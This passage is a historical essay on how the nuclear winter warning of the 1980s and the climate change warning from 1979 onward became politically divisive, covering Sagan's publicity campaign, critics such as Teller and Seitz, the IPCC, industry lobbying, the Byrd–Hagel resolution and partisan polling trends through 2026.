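Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* reports that the director of NASA's Ames centre was terrified of antagonising the Reagan administration, and dropped his objections to the study only after Sagan intervened. Sagan had not made a major scientific contribution to the paper. His colleagues needed his fame to get them through the controversy they expected, partly because NASA feared that politicians would retaliate by cutting its funding, but he was also the member of the group whose politics were best known.

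In April 1983 the organisers of a planned conference in Washington hired a public relations firm, Porter & Novelli, for a campaign that eventually cost $100,000. On 30 October more than 10 million Americans received the Sunday newspaper supplement *Parade*. In its cover article, *Nuclear Winter*, Sagan (1983) described frozen farmland and mass starvation, and raised the possibility of human extinction. He wrote that more than 100 scientists had scrutinised the results, and admitted that the real effects might be milder than the group had calculated.

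The conference opened the next day, with a television link to scientists in Moscow. Fellman recalls in *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold* that Sagan told the audience he wished his subject were only a Halloween ghost story. *Science* did not publish the TTAPS paper until 23 December. Sagan's essay on what governments should do about nuclear winter appeared at about the same time, in the Winter 1983–84 issue of *Foreign Affairs*.

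The magazine Reason compared this order of events to stock-market manipulation. The comparison was partly unfair, because specialists had discussed the work at a review meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in April. But the public heard the conclusion almost two months before most scientists could read the full paper, so sceptics had good reason to complain that they could not check it.

The organisers tried to keep the conference free of politics by limiting it to science and excluding nuclear strategy, but the rule was hard to follow. When the consumer advocate Ralph Nader asked whether a first strike would amount to suicide, Sagan said that this was a policy question. When pressed, he replied that a nation that made an effective first strike, "Nation A", would have killed itself even if its target, "Nation B", never fired back.

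With less publicity, the nuclear winter warning might have attracted little notice. In the mid-1970s scientists warned that a nuclear war could destroy much of the ozone layer, and the National Academy of Sciences studied the danger. They ran no publicity campaign, the peace movement was weak at the time, and the press paid comparatively little attention.

### How the warning joined the freeze movement

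By 1983 the peace movement was strong again. In the United States, its main demand was a nuclear freeze, under which both superpowers would stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. The Reagan administration was expanding the American arsenal and had just proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a missile shield that critics called "Star Wars". Any new finding about the horrors of nuclear war was bound to help opponents of the build-up.

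Sagan was already an outspoken critic of the arms race and had helped write the passage on nuclear weapons in President Carter's farewell address. The ecologist Paul Ehrlich, the conference's other celebrity, was best known for *The Population Bomb*, and Reason's article opens with his failed predictions of disaster. Conservatives already thought these two men were likely to raise false alarms.

The proposed remedy made the warning harder for supporters of the arms build-up to accept. In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan suggested that nuclear winter could not happen below a threshold of between 500 and 2,000 warheads worldwide, and called for cuts to below that level. The United States and the Soviet Union together had more than 50,000 nuclear weapons, so he was asking for a reduction of at least 96%. He also wanted changes to first-strike policy and less reliance on missile defence. Someone who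 believed that a large arsenal kept the peace could accept the climate science only by also accepting that the arsenal might destroy the country that owned it.

This looks like solution aversion, although Sagan's remedy was not the only one available. Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024), in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, a review for the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), list other proposals from scientists at the time, including treaties against targeting cities and a switch to low-yield or burrowing weapons. Reason argued that the theory strengthened the case for newer weapons, civil defence and SDI, since burning cities produce the most smoke and a missile shield would save some of them. Reagan used nuclear winter to justify SDI. Hawks could therefore have adopted the warning, much as Reagan's economists later did with ozone. But Reason's article attacked the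 science even while offering hawkish remedies, so a more acceptable solution did not by itself make the danger more believable.

People associated nuclear winter with the nuclear freeze movement more than with a political party. A large share of the American public supported a freeze, so the association probably helped the theory reach people even as it put off the officials who controlled the weapons.

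### The critics

Edward Teller, the most prominent critic, was a nuclear physicist at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, and a leading supporter of SDI. He and Sagan argued their cases before Congress in 1984. Fred Singer, later a sceptical witness at the 1995 ozone hearing, questioned the theory in *Nature* and *Science*. So did Russell Seitz, an associate of Harvard's Center for International Affairs. John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, who had long opposed predictions of environmental doom, also urged caution.

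Many of their scientific objections were reasonable:

- Smoke would be patchy at first, and any gap lets through more light than an even cloud would.
- Rain would wash out much of the smoke before it reached the stratosphere. Teller pointed out that the air holds about 10,000 times more water than the 225 million tons of smoke in the baseline war.
- Oceans would keep warming the air over the continents.
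- The group assumed that 5% of urban fires would become firestorms, whose powerful updraughts carry smoke very high. Reason's article put the smoke from the Dresden and Hamburg firestorms at no more than 10 kilometres, about half the height that TTAPS assumed.
- Some weapons experts thought that the group had overestimated the smoke tenfold.

Later modellers took up several of these points, but the critics had no models of their own, and some of their arguments were weak. A few compared the smoke to volcanic dust, which mostly scatters sunlight, whereas soot absorbs it.

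The two sides also disagreed about the burden of proof. Sagan and Ehrlich thought it enough to show that a catastrophe was possible, while most critics wanted an estimate of the most likely outcome. Sagan (1986), in *Long-Term Consequences of and Prospects for Recovery from Nuclear War*, observed that military planners always prepared for the worst the Soviet Union might do, yet wanted to assume the best about the climate until someone proved otherwise. He compared nuclear war to Russian roulette with an unknown number of bullets. This is a good argument for taking uncertain risks seriously, but a government could accept it and still not know which precaution to take. His opponents believed that deep cuts to nuclear arsenals might also lead to catastrophe, by making war more likely.

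The political objections were about motive. Teller called Sagan a "propagandizer". In an article for *The National Interest*, Seitz argued that the peace movement had prompted the research, that TTAPS had chosen assumptions to give the results they wanted, and that the campaign was undermining the Western alliance's plans for crises. The *Wall Street Journal* published a version for a much larger audience. Seitz supported his case with scornful remarks from eminent physicists, and Martin wrote to them to ask whether Seitz had quoted them accurately.

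| Physicist | The remark, according to Seitz | Reply to Martin |
|---|---|---|
| Freeman Dyson | The study was atrocious science, but nobody wanted to seem in favour of nuclear war | Did not believe he had said it, but could not prove it |
| Richard Feynman | The group did not know what they were talking about | Could not remember whether the quotation was exact |
| Jonathan Katz | "Humbug" | Confirmed it |
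| Victor Weisskopf | The science was terrible, but perhaps the psychology was good | Might have said "unreliable", which was still his view |

TTAPS did not behave much better. They defended their science and its peer review, but they also attacked Seitz's credentials. Turco described him as a stock investment consultant who had never been the main author of a peer-reviewed paper, though Martin found that both claims were apparently wrong. Neither side would admit that its politics might have affected its judgement. Martin thought politics had affected both, because scientists took the same view of nature, as either fragile or resilient, that they had taken in earlier disputes.

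### "Nuclear autumn"

The most damaging revision came from Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, two climate modellers who had helped develop the theory. In the summer of 1986 they reappraised it in *Foreign Affairs*, the journal that had carried Sagan's essay. They concluded that "nuclear autumn" better described the likely effects, and they questioned Sagan's sharp threshold. Their criticism was unexpected support for the sceptics because they had warned of the danger themselves, and Seitz used it effectively. Thompson and Schneider rejected his interpretation and said that the basic points about nuclear winter still stood.

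The new name made the danger sound milder than it was. In September 1985 Sagan had said that most estimates of summer cooling over the continents fell between 10°C and 25°C. Much less cooling than that can ruin crops. He cited Canadian research in which cooling of two or three degrees did little harm to wheat and barley, but one more degree destroyed the harvest. An "autumn" in July could still cause famine, including in countries that had taken no part in the war. Studies in the early 1990s, using better models, still found average cooling over land of 10°C to 20°C after a large war.

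Weapons laboratories, an unlikely source for such warnings, had reached similar conclusions. In 1983 scientists at Livermore, Teller's own laboratory, estimated in an internal study that a full-scale war could cut sunlight in the northern hemisphere by 90% or more and cool continental land by up to 30°C, according to a National Security Archive text reposted by Portside (2024). The Defense Nuclear Agency spoke of "atmospheric trauma" in a February 1984 briefing, and a National Security Archive collection (2022) includes a chart from it. Some Livermore researchers published findings in line with TTAPS, but the public mostly saw a contest between Sagan and Teller, and the internal study became public only decades later.

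### Soviet support

Soviet officials said scientists had adequately proved nuclear winter and that it would be disastrous for all humankind. They used the theory to attack the American idea of a limited nuclear war. At a congressional hearing, the political scientist Leon Goure said the only lesson Soviet sources drew from it was that the United States should agree to Soviet arms control proposals. He saw no public sign that it had changed Soviet strategy or civil defence. The Pentagon complained that Soviet scientists mostly repeated American analysis, and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) concluded that Moscow was using the theory for political purposes abroad.

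There is good evidence that the Soviet government exploited the theory, but it is much less clear what its leaders believed. In December 1984, American intelligence agencies acknowledged that the leaders' private views were "not known", even after the agencies had questioned a Soviet scientist who had defected. Their assessment, *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter*, is available from The Black Vault.

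The evidence does not support the stronger suspicion that the Soviet Union was behind the theory. The idea can be traced through a dust storm on Mars, a study of ozone and a Swedish journal. American weapons scientists also reached similar results. Soviet praise should have made almost no difference to anyone's estimate of the danger, since Moscow would have welcomed the theory whether or not it was true. But the praise gave the theory's American opponents another reason to distrust it.

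### What governments did

Policymakers in Washington agreed to research more easily than to any other response. In December 1984 the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academy of Sciences, called severe climatic effects a "clear possibility" while stressing the uncertainties. The Defense Nuclear Agency, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation funded studies. The government advertised a national programme worth $50 million over five years, but Sagan complained that the first year brought only $5.5 million. Much of that went to work similar to projects agencies had already approved, and only $500,000 went to the National Science Foundation. The Defense Department and the weapons laboratories received most of the money, and almost none of it paid for research on crops or ecosystems.

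Congress held several hearings and ordered the defense secretary to report on the science and its policy implications. The March 1985 report accepted that nuclear war might have severe effects on the climate, but argued that this possibility "only strengthen[s] the basic imperative" of preventing nuclear war, which in the Pentagon's view meant maintaining a strong deterrent. It explicitly rejected the idea that fear of the climate effects would restrain Soviet leaders enough for the United States to relax its defenses.

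Sagan told two House subcommittees that he would have given the report a D, or perhaps a C minus, if a graduate student had handed it in. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, replied that he had not heard a word of science from Sagan, only something "shallow" and "demagogic". The Los Angeles Times reported the exchange in *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on ‘Nuclear Winter’ Study*. Congress asked for a new version of the report in 1986 and required the administration to discuss joint studies with the Soviet Union.

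The Pentagon could defend its policy without disputing the theory. Australia's government similarly argued that, since nuclear winter would affect everyone, removing American bases would not make Australians safer. The peace movement also mostly fitted the theory to what it already believed. Scouras and colleagues could not establish that the United States or the Soviet Union changed any nuclear policy or strategy because of nuclear winter.

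### Influence without a change in war plans

The theory of nuclear winter affected the debate over nuclear weapons, although historians have largely judged it a failure as a political campaign. They are right about the 1980s if success means the deep cuts that Sagan wanted. But within two years of the *Parade* article, Congress had required the Pentagon to respond to the theory, officials had conceded that it might be correct, and Reagan had called it "theoretically possible". Teller's extensive efforts to oppose it also suggest that people in power took it seriously.

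The best evidence for a larger effect comes from Mikhail Gorbachev, who, according to Smithsonian magazine, told Reagan in 1988 that Sagan had been a major influence on ending proliferation. Martin adds that some Soviet scientists who worked on nuclear winter were close to Gorbachev and seem to have used it to shape his disarmament proposals. Gorbachev's remark deserves some weight because he was in a position to know his own reasons, but he made it in a diplomatic meeting, about a famous American who supported policies he was promoting. He also had other reasons to want to end the arms race, so the remark does not show that he would have acted differently without the theory. Scouras and colleagues found no definitive evidence that nuclear winter had a significant effect on the arms reductions of the late 1980s.

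The Reagan administration had committed itself to an arms build-up before anyone had heard of nuclear winter, so the warning's political label cannot have caused that policy, though it did give officials a convenient reason not to reconsider. The remedy was probably a bigger obstacle to a stronger response. DuPont could hope to sell a substitute for CFCs, but the Pentagon saw no substitute for nuclear deterrence, and deep cuts to the arsenal would have been safe only if the Soviet Union made them too. A conservative astronomer would have faced the same problem as Sagan.

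Scouras and colleagues attribute the later loss of interest mainly to the end of the Cold War, with impractical remedies, politics and scientific uncertainty as further causes. But by their own count, publications rose sharply after 1983 and had already fallen to one or two a year by 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. Relations between the superpowers were improving by then, which may explain part of the decline, but Thompson and Schneider's revision and the lack of any acceptable remedy probably explain more of it.

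The George C. Marshall Institute also came out of this quarrel. Supporters of SDI founded it in 1984, and its scientists later turned to climate change.

### Official reviews after forty years

Research revived in 2007, when a group including Toon and the climate scientist Alan Robock modelled a nuclear war between India and Pakistan. They found that smoke from the burning cities could cool the world by an average of 1.25°C for years. Another study by Robock's group put the cooling from a large war at 7 or 8°C. The papers often ended with calls for disarmament, so readers who had distrusted the scientists of the 1980s had the same reason to distrust the new research.

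In 2018 researchers at the Los Alamos National Laboratory, another designer of nuclear weapons, studied the war between India and Pakistan and found no nuclear winter. They used the same scenario and climate model as an earlier paper that had predicted up to 1.6°C of cooling. The results differed because the fires in the Los Alamos simulation sent much less smoke high into the atmosphere. Robock and Toon replied that the modelled fire did not resemble one in a densely populated city.

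Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, argues that scientific opinion divides by employer. In his account, university and civilian scientists find severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories, which stand to gain from an aggressive nuclear posture, play it down. This labels the sceptics by their interests, much as the people giving the warning were labelled by their politics. Ross himself favours one side, and the division is less clear than he suggests. Livermore researchers examined the disagreement in 2020 and found a larger effect than Los Alamos had, though a shorter one than the earlier paper had predicted. Livermore's results in the 1980s do not fit the pattern either.

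In the 2024 APL review, Scouras and colleagues found that people's views on nuclear winter closely followed their views on nuclear weapons. They thought that scientists had used uncertain results to promote disarmament, and that officials had used the uncertainty as an excuse to do nothing. They also worried that, in such a small field, the only people qualified to review a paper might be its authors' close colleagues. But they thought the idea that the science was purely political had been largely discredited. They recommended more research but not large cuts in nuclear weapons, which they considered unrealistic.

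By then Congress had commissioned an independent assessment through a defence law for 2021, and in June 2025 a National Academies committee published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. The committee proposed four scenarios for future research, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead. It did no modelling and did not estimate how much any of these wars would cool the planet. It found large uncertainties at every stage, especially in how cities burn and how people would respond. It also criticised earlier studies that assumed countries would use their whole arsenals, when about half was more likely. Its main recommendation was that different groups run the same scenarios through their models and compare the results, as climate scientists already do.

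An official committee with members from many disciplines was much harder to dismiss as part of the peace movement than Sagan had been. The committee largely avoided saying which studies were more credible, Ross notes, and this helped keep it out of the dispute. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that committee members urged researchers to concentrate less on extreme cases. People on each side could still fit the committee's work into the old argument. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for Los Alamos and Livermore, funded the study, so anyone who distrusts the laboratories has grounds for suspicion. Before publication, Robock (2025) wrote in *Earth in Flames*, an announcement of his new book with Toon, that he hoped the study would remind the world of the dangers of keeping nuclear arsenals.

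The proposed comparisons could weaken the political label more than the committee's standing did. If civilian and weapons scientists agreed on the inputs in advance, people would have less reason to suspect either group of choosing them to get a particular answer. Ross writes that the two groups do not currently collaborate.

A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war. China was the only nuclear-armed country to vote for the study, and the United States abstained.

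## Climate change, 1979–1997: how a warning heard by both parties became partisan

Burning coal, oil and gas releases carbon dioxide, which warms the planet because it lets sunlight reach the ground but absorbs some of the heat the ground gives off. By the end of the 1970s, two decades of measurements on Mauna Loa in Hawaii had shown its concentration in the air rising from about 315 parts per million to about 335. Those who worried about this were mostly scientists writing to each other and to officials. The American Institute of Physics' *Climate Change in the 70s* describes a March 1975 letter in which Michael MacCracken, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, complained that scientists at the federal energy agency were neglecting carbon dioxide. The agency was promoting coal as the country's main fuel for the next century.

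In 1979 a National Academy of Sciences panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney compared the available climate models. It estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. Each doubling has roughly the same effect, so the central estimate for a rise from concentration C₀ to C is:

warming = 3°C × log₂(C / C₀)

The increase measured on Mauna Loa would therefore cause about 0.27°C of warming, too little for anyone to feel. The report's foreword warned that the oceans would delay even that warming, so governments that waited to see it might act too late.

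At first, neither party had a position on climate change to defend. *Framework Agreement on Climate Change*, a history by the EPA officials Hecht and Tirpak, traces federal climate planning back to a group organised under Nixon in 1974. Carter treated climate change as a factor in energy policy, while Reagan did not make it a priority. Some of the early interest had been in cooling. After a conference at Brown University, several participants wrote to Nixon that the world might be returning to glacial conditions, a warning that critics of climate science could later point to as a false alarm.

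The oil industry took a public position before either party did. According to *Early oil industry disinformation on global warming*, the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, played down the threat of global warming in a booklet on energy policy in August 1980. This was a single booklet, however, and most accounts date organised opposition from 1989.

### The summer of 1988

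In June 1988, during a severe drought, the NASA climate scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that global warming had already begun and that human activities, especially energy use, were a major cause. He said he was 99% certain that the warming was not a chance variation. Tim Wirth, a Democrat, had arranged the hearing, but Hansen worked for a Republican administration, and his testimony did not immediately divide the parties.

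That August, George H. W. Bush, the Republican presidential candidate, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with the "White House effect". He also called for an international conference on the environment (Wampler, 2015, *U.S. Climate Change Policy in the 1980s*). In September, Margaret Thatcher told the Royal Society that humanity might unwittingly have begun a massive experiment with the planet.

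Thatcher was an unlikely person to warn about climate change, but cutting emissions suited her better than it suited most conservatives. Robert Reinstein, who negotiated for the United States on climate and ozone, said in his ADST oral history that her government was already moving electricity generation away from coal for other reasons. Britain could therefore take a greener position than the United States at little extra cost.

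### A panel of governments

Later in 1988 two United Nations agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to assess the research. Scientists write its reports, but its members are governments, whose representatives approve the summaries line by line.

The Reagan administration wanted this arrangement. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Creating the IPCC*, the administration feared further strong statements from independent scientists, like those who had met in Toronto that June, but did not want a UN body in control either. A literature review published by Open Philanthropy likewise describes the panel as an attempt to "reassert governmental control" over the science. Hecht and Tirpak credit an alliance between the EPA and the State Department, formed during the ozone negotiations,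 with helping to establish the panel. It could thus draw support from officials who wanted a treaty as well as those who wanted to restrain the scientists.

Government control made the experts more cautious but harder to dismiss. Oil exporters and a Republican White House had to approve the summaries, so there was little reason to expect the panel to raise false alarms on behalf of environmentalists. Its first report, in 1990, largely confirmed Hansen's testimony, according to Dunlap and McCright's *The Climate Change Denial Campaign*. But the report was more guarded than Hansen had been, saying that unequivocal evidence of human influence was probably at least a decade away.

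The same design let critics call the science political. Agrawala (1997), in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, describes the panel as precariously balanced between scientific soundness and political acceptability. Reinstein thought that excluding industry also hurt the panel. In the ozone talks, chemical company experts had sat behind him and answered his technical questions. Fossil fuel companies had no comparable role in the climate panel, so they had less reason to defend its conclusions.

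### Bush's retreat

In February 1989 the State Department's briefing papers for the new Bush administration said of climate change, "We simply cannot wait". They warned that the United States could not persuade other countries to act unless it acted too. Three years later Bush refused to accept any binding target for emissions.

Wampler attributes the change to growing opposition from business. Hecht and Tirpak, who worked for the government at the time, say that the refusal rested largely on forecasts of the economic cost. But they also say that the preference for voluntary goals reflected Republican views about regulation. Both motives supported the same position, so it is hard to tell from the record how much each contributed.

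In June 1992 more than 150 governments signed the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change in Rio de Janeiro. It aimed to return emissions to 1990 levels by the end of the century but did not require any country to do so. For that reason, even the main industry group opposing limits on emissions urged US senators to vote for it. The Senate approved it by voice vote that October.

### Industry, think tanks and the new Congress

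That group was the Global Climate Coalition, which the National Association of Manufacturers had started in June 1989. According to *Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022), its members were reacting to what they considered a "very alarmist presentation" by Hansen. They had also just seen the Montreal Protocol impose mandatory cuts on chemical companies. The coalition grew from 16 organisations to 79 in two years. Electric utilities and the coal, steel and rail industries made up about 45% of its membership on average, and oil and gas about 15%.

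The coalition argued that the science was uncertain, that cutting emissions would be expensive, and that developing countries would have to make cuts too. A Democrat from a coal state could use all three arguments as easily as a Republican.

The George C. Marshall Institute's opposition was more ideological. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by Oreskes and Conway, follows a few of the institute's physicists from the defence of Reagan's missile shield to disputes over acid rain, ozone and climate. One was Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences (not the Russell Seitz who attacked nuclear winter). Oreskes and Conway argue that these men saw environmental regulation as a step towards socialism. In 1989 the institute published a report suggesting that changes in the sun could explain much of the warming, and its authors briefed the Bush White House.

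Other conservative think tanks joined in. *Defeating Kyoto* (McCright and Dunlap, 2003) found 224 documents on global warming that 14 of them had produced or circulated between 1990 and 1997. The documents claimed that the evidence was weak, warming would do more good than harm, and the proposed policies would do more harm than good. In an October 1997 speech outside the Capitol, David Ridenour of the National Center for Public Policy Research said that some climate scientists would do anything to keep their federal grants. He was accusing them of self-interest rather than political bias, but listeners who already distrusted government spending were the most likely to believe him.

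When Republicans took control of Congress in 1995, these critics gained allies who could choose the witnesses at hearings. The House subcommittee that challenged the ozone science that year also held hearings on global warming and dioxins. At the ozone hearing, Democrat Lynn Rivers asked John Doolittle which peer-reviewed papers supported his doubts. Doolittle refused to get involved in "a mumbo-jumbo of peer-reviewed documents", arguing that politics within science intimidated dissenters. Democratic congressman George Brown later wrote that the three hearings had produced no credible evidence of misconduct. Some Republicans objected to their party's new direction and founded Republicans for Environmental Protection in 1995.

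That December the IPCC concluded that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate". That month, according to Brulle, the Global Climate Coalition's own scientists told it in a memo that nearly all of the sceptics' scientific arguments were false. The coalition still joined an attack on Benjamin Santer, the lead author of the chapter that supported the IPCC's conclusion. Critics accused him of removing references to uncertainty for political reasons and evading peer review, and Frederick Seitz criticised him in an opinion article in the *Wall Street Journal*.

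The panel's chairman, Bert Bolin, explained the changes in detail, and in July 1996 the parties to the climate convention endorsed the report. An IPCC official called the attack "totally ineffective". That was probably true among diplomats, since their own governments had approved the panel's summary. American voters and members of Congress had not taken part in approving the summary and had less reason to trust it. The oil company BP left the coalition that October.

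### Al Gore

Al Gore's advocacy linked the warning to the Democratic Party. He held hearings on the greenhouse effect as a congressman in the early 1980s. At a Senate hearing he chaired in May 1989, NASA scientist Hansen revealed that the White House budget office had altered his written testimony to make his conclusions seem less certain. The episode set Gore and Hansen against a Republican White House. In 1992 Gore published *Earth in the Balance*, a bestseller on the environment, and became the Democratic candidate for vice president. Bush, who had promised four years earlier to fight the greenhouse effect, mocked him as "Ozone Man".

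As vice president, Gore could make climate change a higher priority for the government, but any Republican who disliked the administration now had a reason to dislike the issue too. He also could not get his own party to support much action. The Clinton administration's climate plan of October 1993 relied entirely on voluntary measures, although Democrats controlled both houses of Congress. McCright and Dunlap note that congressional Democrats had shown only modest support for climate legislation even before they lost their majority.

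### Organised doubt or party cues?

Scholars disagree about who made the warning partisan. Some argue that industry and conservative organisations manufactured doubt about the science and Republican politicians adopted that doubt. Others argue that Republican voters turned against the warning because they heard it from Democrats.

Oreskes and Conway use archives, published documents and interviews to argue that doubt was organised. These sources are good for establishing who said what and when, but less good for measuring the effect on other people. McCright and Dunlap tried to measure that effect by classifying and counting 287 testimonies from the 37 congressional hearings between 1990 and 1997 that dealt mainly with global warming. They paid particular attention to five prominent sceptics, including Fred Singer.

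| Testimonies at global warming hearings | 1992 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| All witnesses | 71 | 26 |
| Research scientists, not counting the five sceptics or government administrators | 34 | 1 |
| Industry representatives, sceptics and other think tank fellows | 8 | 14 |
| The five sceptics alone | 2 | 1 |

By 1997 the sceptics were giving as much testimony as other research scientists, but each group had only one witness. Nearly all of the industry side's testimony that year came from people other than the five sceptics. More importantly, Congress had almost stopped inviting scientists and was hearing mainly from interest groups, so doubt about the science may have mattered less than who would pay.

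McCright and Dunlap also searched seven large newspapers for articles that cited the sceptics or five leading climate scientists. In 1990 the scientists appeared in 33 articles and the sceptics in 10. Both groups then almost disappeared from the news, and by 1996 and 1997 they appeared about equally often. The approaching Kyoto conference probably brought both groups back into the papers, but it does not explain why the sceptics regained so much more of their former coverage than the scientists did. McCright and Dunlap blame the journalistic habit of quoting two opposing sides regardless of how expert opinion is divided.

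But they concede that the conservative campaign did not significantly change the public's belief in global warming or its support for the Kyoto treaty. They cite two national polls from 1998 in which large majorities considered warming a real problem and favoured ratification. Their evidence therefore helps explain what happened in Congress in the 1990s better than the later split among voters.

Merkley and Stecula used software to identify party cues in news coverage and compared these with their poll-based measure of voters' scepticism. They also ran an experiment on 3,000 Americans to test whether such cues could change their opinions. Tesler based his similar finding on experiments and on comparisons over time and between countries.

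The polling evidence for the 1990s is much thinner. Merkley and Stecula have quarterly figures only from 2001. Before that they have one figure a year, or about a dozen up to the Kyoto conference. Their experiment shows that party cues can influence people, but it cannot show that Gore's speeches did so in 1992. Counting cues also leaves out how persuasive each speaker was. The Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, which pairs an essay by Merkley and Stecula with a reply, reproduces the objection that a confident sceptic with a good story will persuade more people than a nervous scientist full of caveats.

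Both accounts could be true, because they partly explain different things. Think tanks could have supplied Republican politicians with arguments, while prominent Democrats gave Republican voters a reason to want them. The dates rule out the simplest version of the party-cue account, in which the opposition began as a reaction to Democrats like Gore, because industry and the Marshall Institute had organised against emission limits by 1989, while Bush was still publicly committed to action.

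### The Byrd–Hagel resolution

On 25 July 1997, less than five months before governments met in Kyoto to agree on binding emissions cuts, the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from coal-producing West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. In it, the Senate warned that it would not approve a treaty that required cuts from the United States but not from developing countries, or one that would seriously harm the American economy.

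No Democratic senator voted against the resolution, even though their own president was preparing to negotiate such a treaty. If the warning's association with Democrats had been the main obstacle, Democratic senators should have resisted the resolution. Cost and foreign competition were enough to turn senators of both parties against Kyoto-style terms.

The unanimous vote exaggerates how much senators agreed. A senator could vote for the resolution out of a desire for a strong treaty and hope that developing countries would join, or in the expectation that they never would. The vote also did not measure whether senators believed the science.

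The Senate had approved the Montreal Protocol 83–0 even though it gave developing countries a ten-year grace period. But the ozone treaty affected only a few chemicals, and Reagan's economists had found that its benefits far exceeded its costs. Limits on carbon dioxide would affect almost every factory and power station, so exempting foreign competitors looked much more expensive.

The Global Climate Coalition had worked to make the treaty look expensive. William O'Keefe, who led it, said it met members of Congress every week and helped Byrd and Hagel gather votes for their resolution. He had reason to claim credit, and coal-state senators might have passed the resolution without him. The coalition's economic studies may have mattered more. Paul Bernstein, one of the economists who produced them, later said they had deliberately ignored the costs of failing to act. Cost was a real obstacle,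 but opponents of the treaty had exaggerated it.

In December Gore flew to Kyoto and told the American negotiators to be more flexible. The resulting protocol would have required the United States to cut its emissions to an average of 7% below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. It required no cuts from developing countries, so it failed the Senate's first condition, and Clinton never submitted it for approval. According to Brulle, the coalition then struggled to raise money for a further campaign because its members thought the resolution and the Republican majority had already stopped the treaty.

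Most voters had not yet divided along party lines. In Gallup's polls from the late 1990s, close to half of both Republicans and Democrats said that the effects of global warming had already begun. *US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change* (Egan and Mullin, 2023) also reports that the two parties' supporters responded similarly when the issue first attracted political attention. The Senate rejected Kyoto's terms before the public divided over the warning, so public division cannot have caused the rejection.

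## Climate change since 1998: delay, partisan lawmaking and attempts to change the messengers

During the 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush promised to limit carbon dioxide from power stations. In March 2001, less than two months after taking office, he dropped the promise, citing energy prices, and rejected the Kyoto Protocol. In a poll that year, 52% of Republicans still agreed with scientists that the Earth was getting warmer more because of pollution from human activities than because of natural changes, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* Gallup has repeated the question since, most recently in March 2026.

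| Share who mainly blame human activities | 2001 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 72% | 90% | +18 |
| Independents | 59% | 65% | +6 |
| Republicans | 52% | 28% | −24 |

The gap between the parties grew from 20 points to 62, and Republicans account for somewhat more than half of the increase. The country as a whole barely moved, from about 61% in 2001 (a simple average of the three groups) to 64% in 2026. Some of the widening may come from people changing parties rather than changing their minds, but Gallup interviews a new sample each time, so its polls cannot show how much.

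The Pew Research Center found a slightly smaller gap in 2026, with 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans attributing climate change to human activity. Both figures are lower than Gallup's, probably because Pew also let people answer that they saw no evidence of warming. The Republican figure had not changed since 2016, which suggests that most of the Republican shift on this question came earlier. But Republicans' worry has continued to decline. In 2026, 6% told Gallup that they worried a great deal about warming, the lowest share it has recorded.

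### Gore's film and the stolen emails

Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006, six years after he lost the presidential election to Bush. It won an Academy Award, and in 2007 Gore shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the IPCC. The shared prize publicly associated a panel of governments with one of America's best-known Democrats.

Bob Inglis, a Republican from South Carolina, was first elected to Congress in 1992. The Christian Science Monitor's *GOP group aims to educate fellow Republicans on climate change* quotes him as saying that all he knew was that Gore was for action, "and that was the end of the inquiry for me". He was simply following a party cue, and the scientists played no part in his reaction. He was recalling his early years in Congress, so he had formed this opinion long before the film.

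Big Think's *Gallup Analysis* summarises a report by the sociologist Riley Dunlap, who found that supporters of both parties were following their own leaders, with Democrats growing more concerned about warming while Republicans remained relatively unconcerned. Some of the gap between the parties in the years around Gore's film therefore came from Democrats accepting the warning more firmly.

Republican leaders had not yet united against capping emissions. John McCain, the party's presidential candidate in 2008, had sponsored a bill to cap emissions and let companies trade permits. When the House passed a similar Democratic bill in June 2009, by 219 to 212, eight Republicans voted for it. Forty-four Democrats voted against it, many of them from areas that depended on coal, heavy industry or farming. The Senate never voted on the bill.

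In November 2009, weeks before a United Nations climate conference in Copenhagen, someone posted more than 1,000 emails taken from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia in England. Critics seized on one in which the unit's director, Phil Jones, mentioned a "trick" to "hide the decline". He was referring to tree-ring data that stopped matching thermometer readings after about 1960. Several inquiries found no evidence that the scientists had fabricated results, although one inquiry faulted them for being reluctant to share data with critics.

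The emails could do damage that Gore could not, because they seemed to show how the scientists themselves behaved. Even a listener who had never thought about the scientists' politics might conclude that they would raise a false alarm. In 2010, 50% of Americans attributed warming to human activity, Gallup's lowest national figure. But Americans were also still feeling the effects of a deep recession, and Republicans were campaigning against the Democrats' climate bill, so the poll cannot show how much of the fall came from the emails.

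### The price of breaking ranks

Inglis changed his mind about climate change after visiting Antarctica and the Great Barrier Reef with the House Science Committee. In 2009 he proposed a carbon tax, with a matching cut in payroll taxes so that the government would not grow. He voted against the Democrats' bill. He still lost the Republican primary runoff to Trey Gowdy in June 2010, by about 71% to 29%.

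Climate was only one of his problems. He had also voted for the 2008 bank rescue, which made incumbents vulnerable that year, and had opposed sending more troops to Iraq. His defeat therefore doesn't show what a Republican would have lost by breaking with the party on climate alone. Other Republicans could still decide that the subject was dangerous without knowing this.

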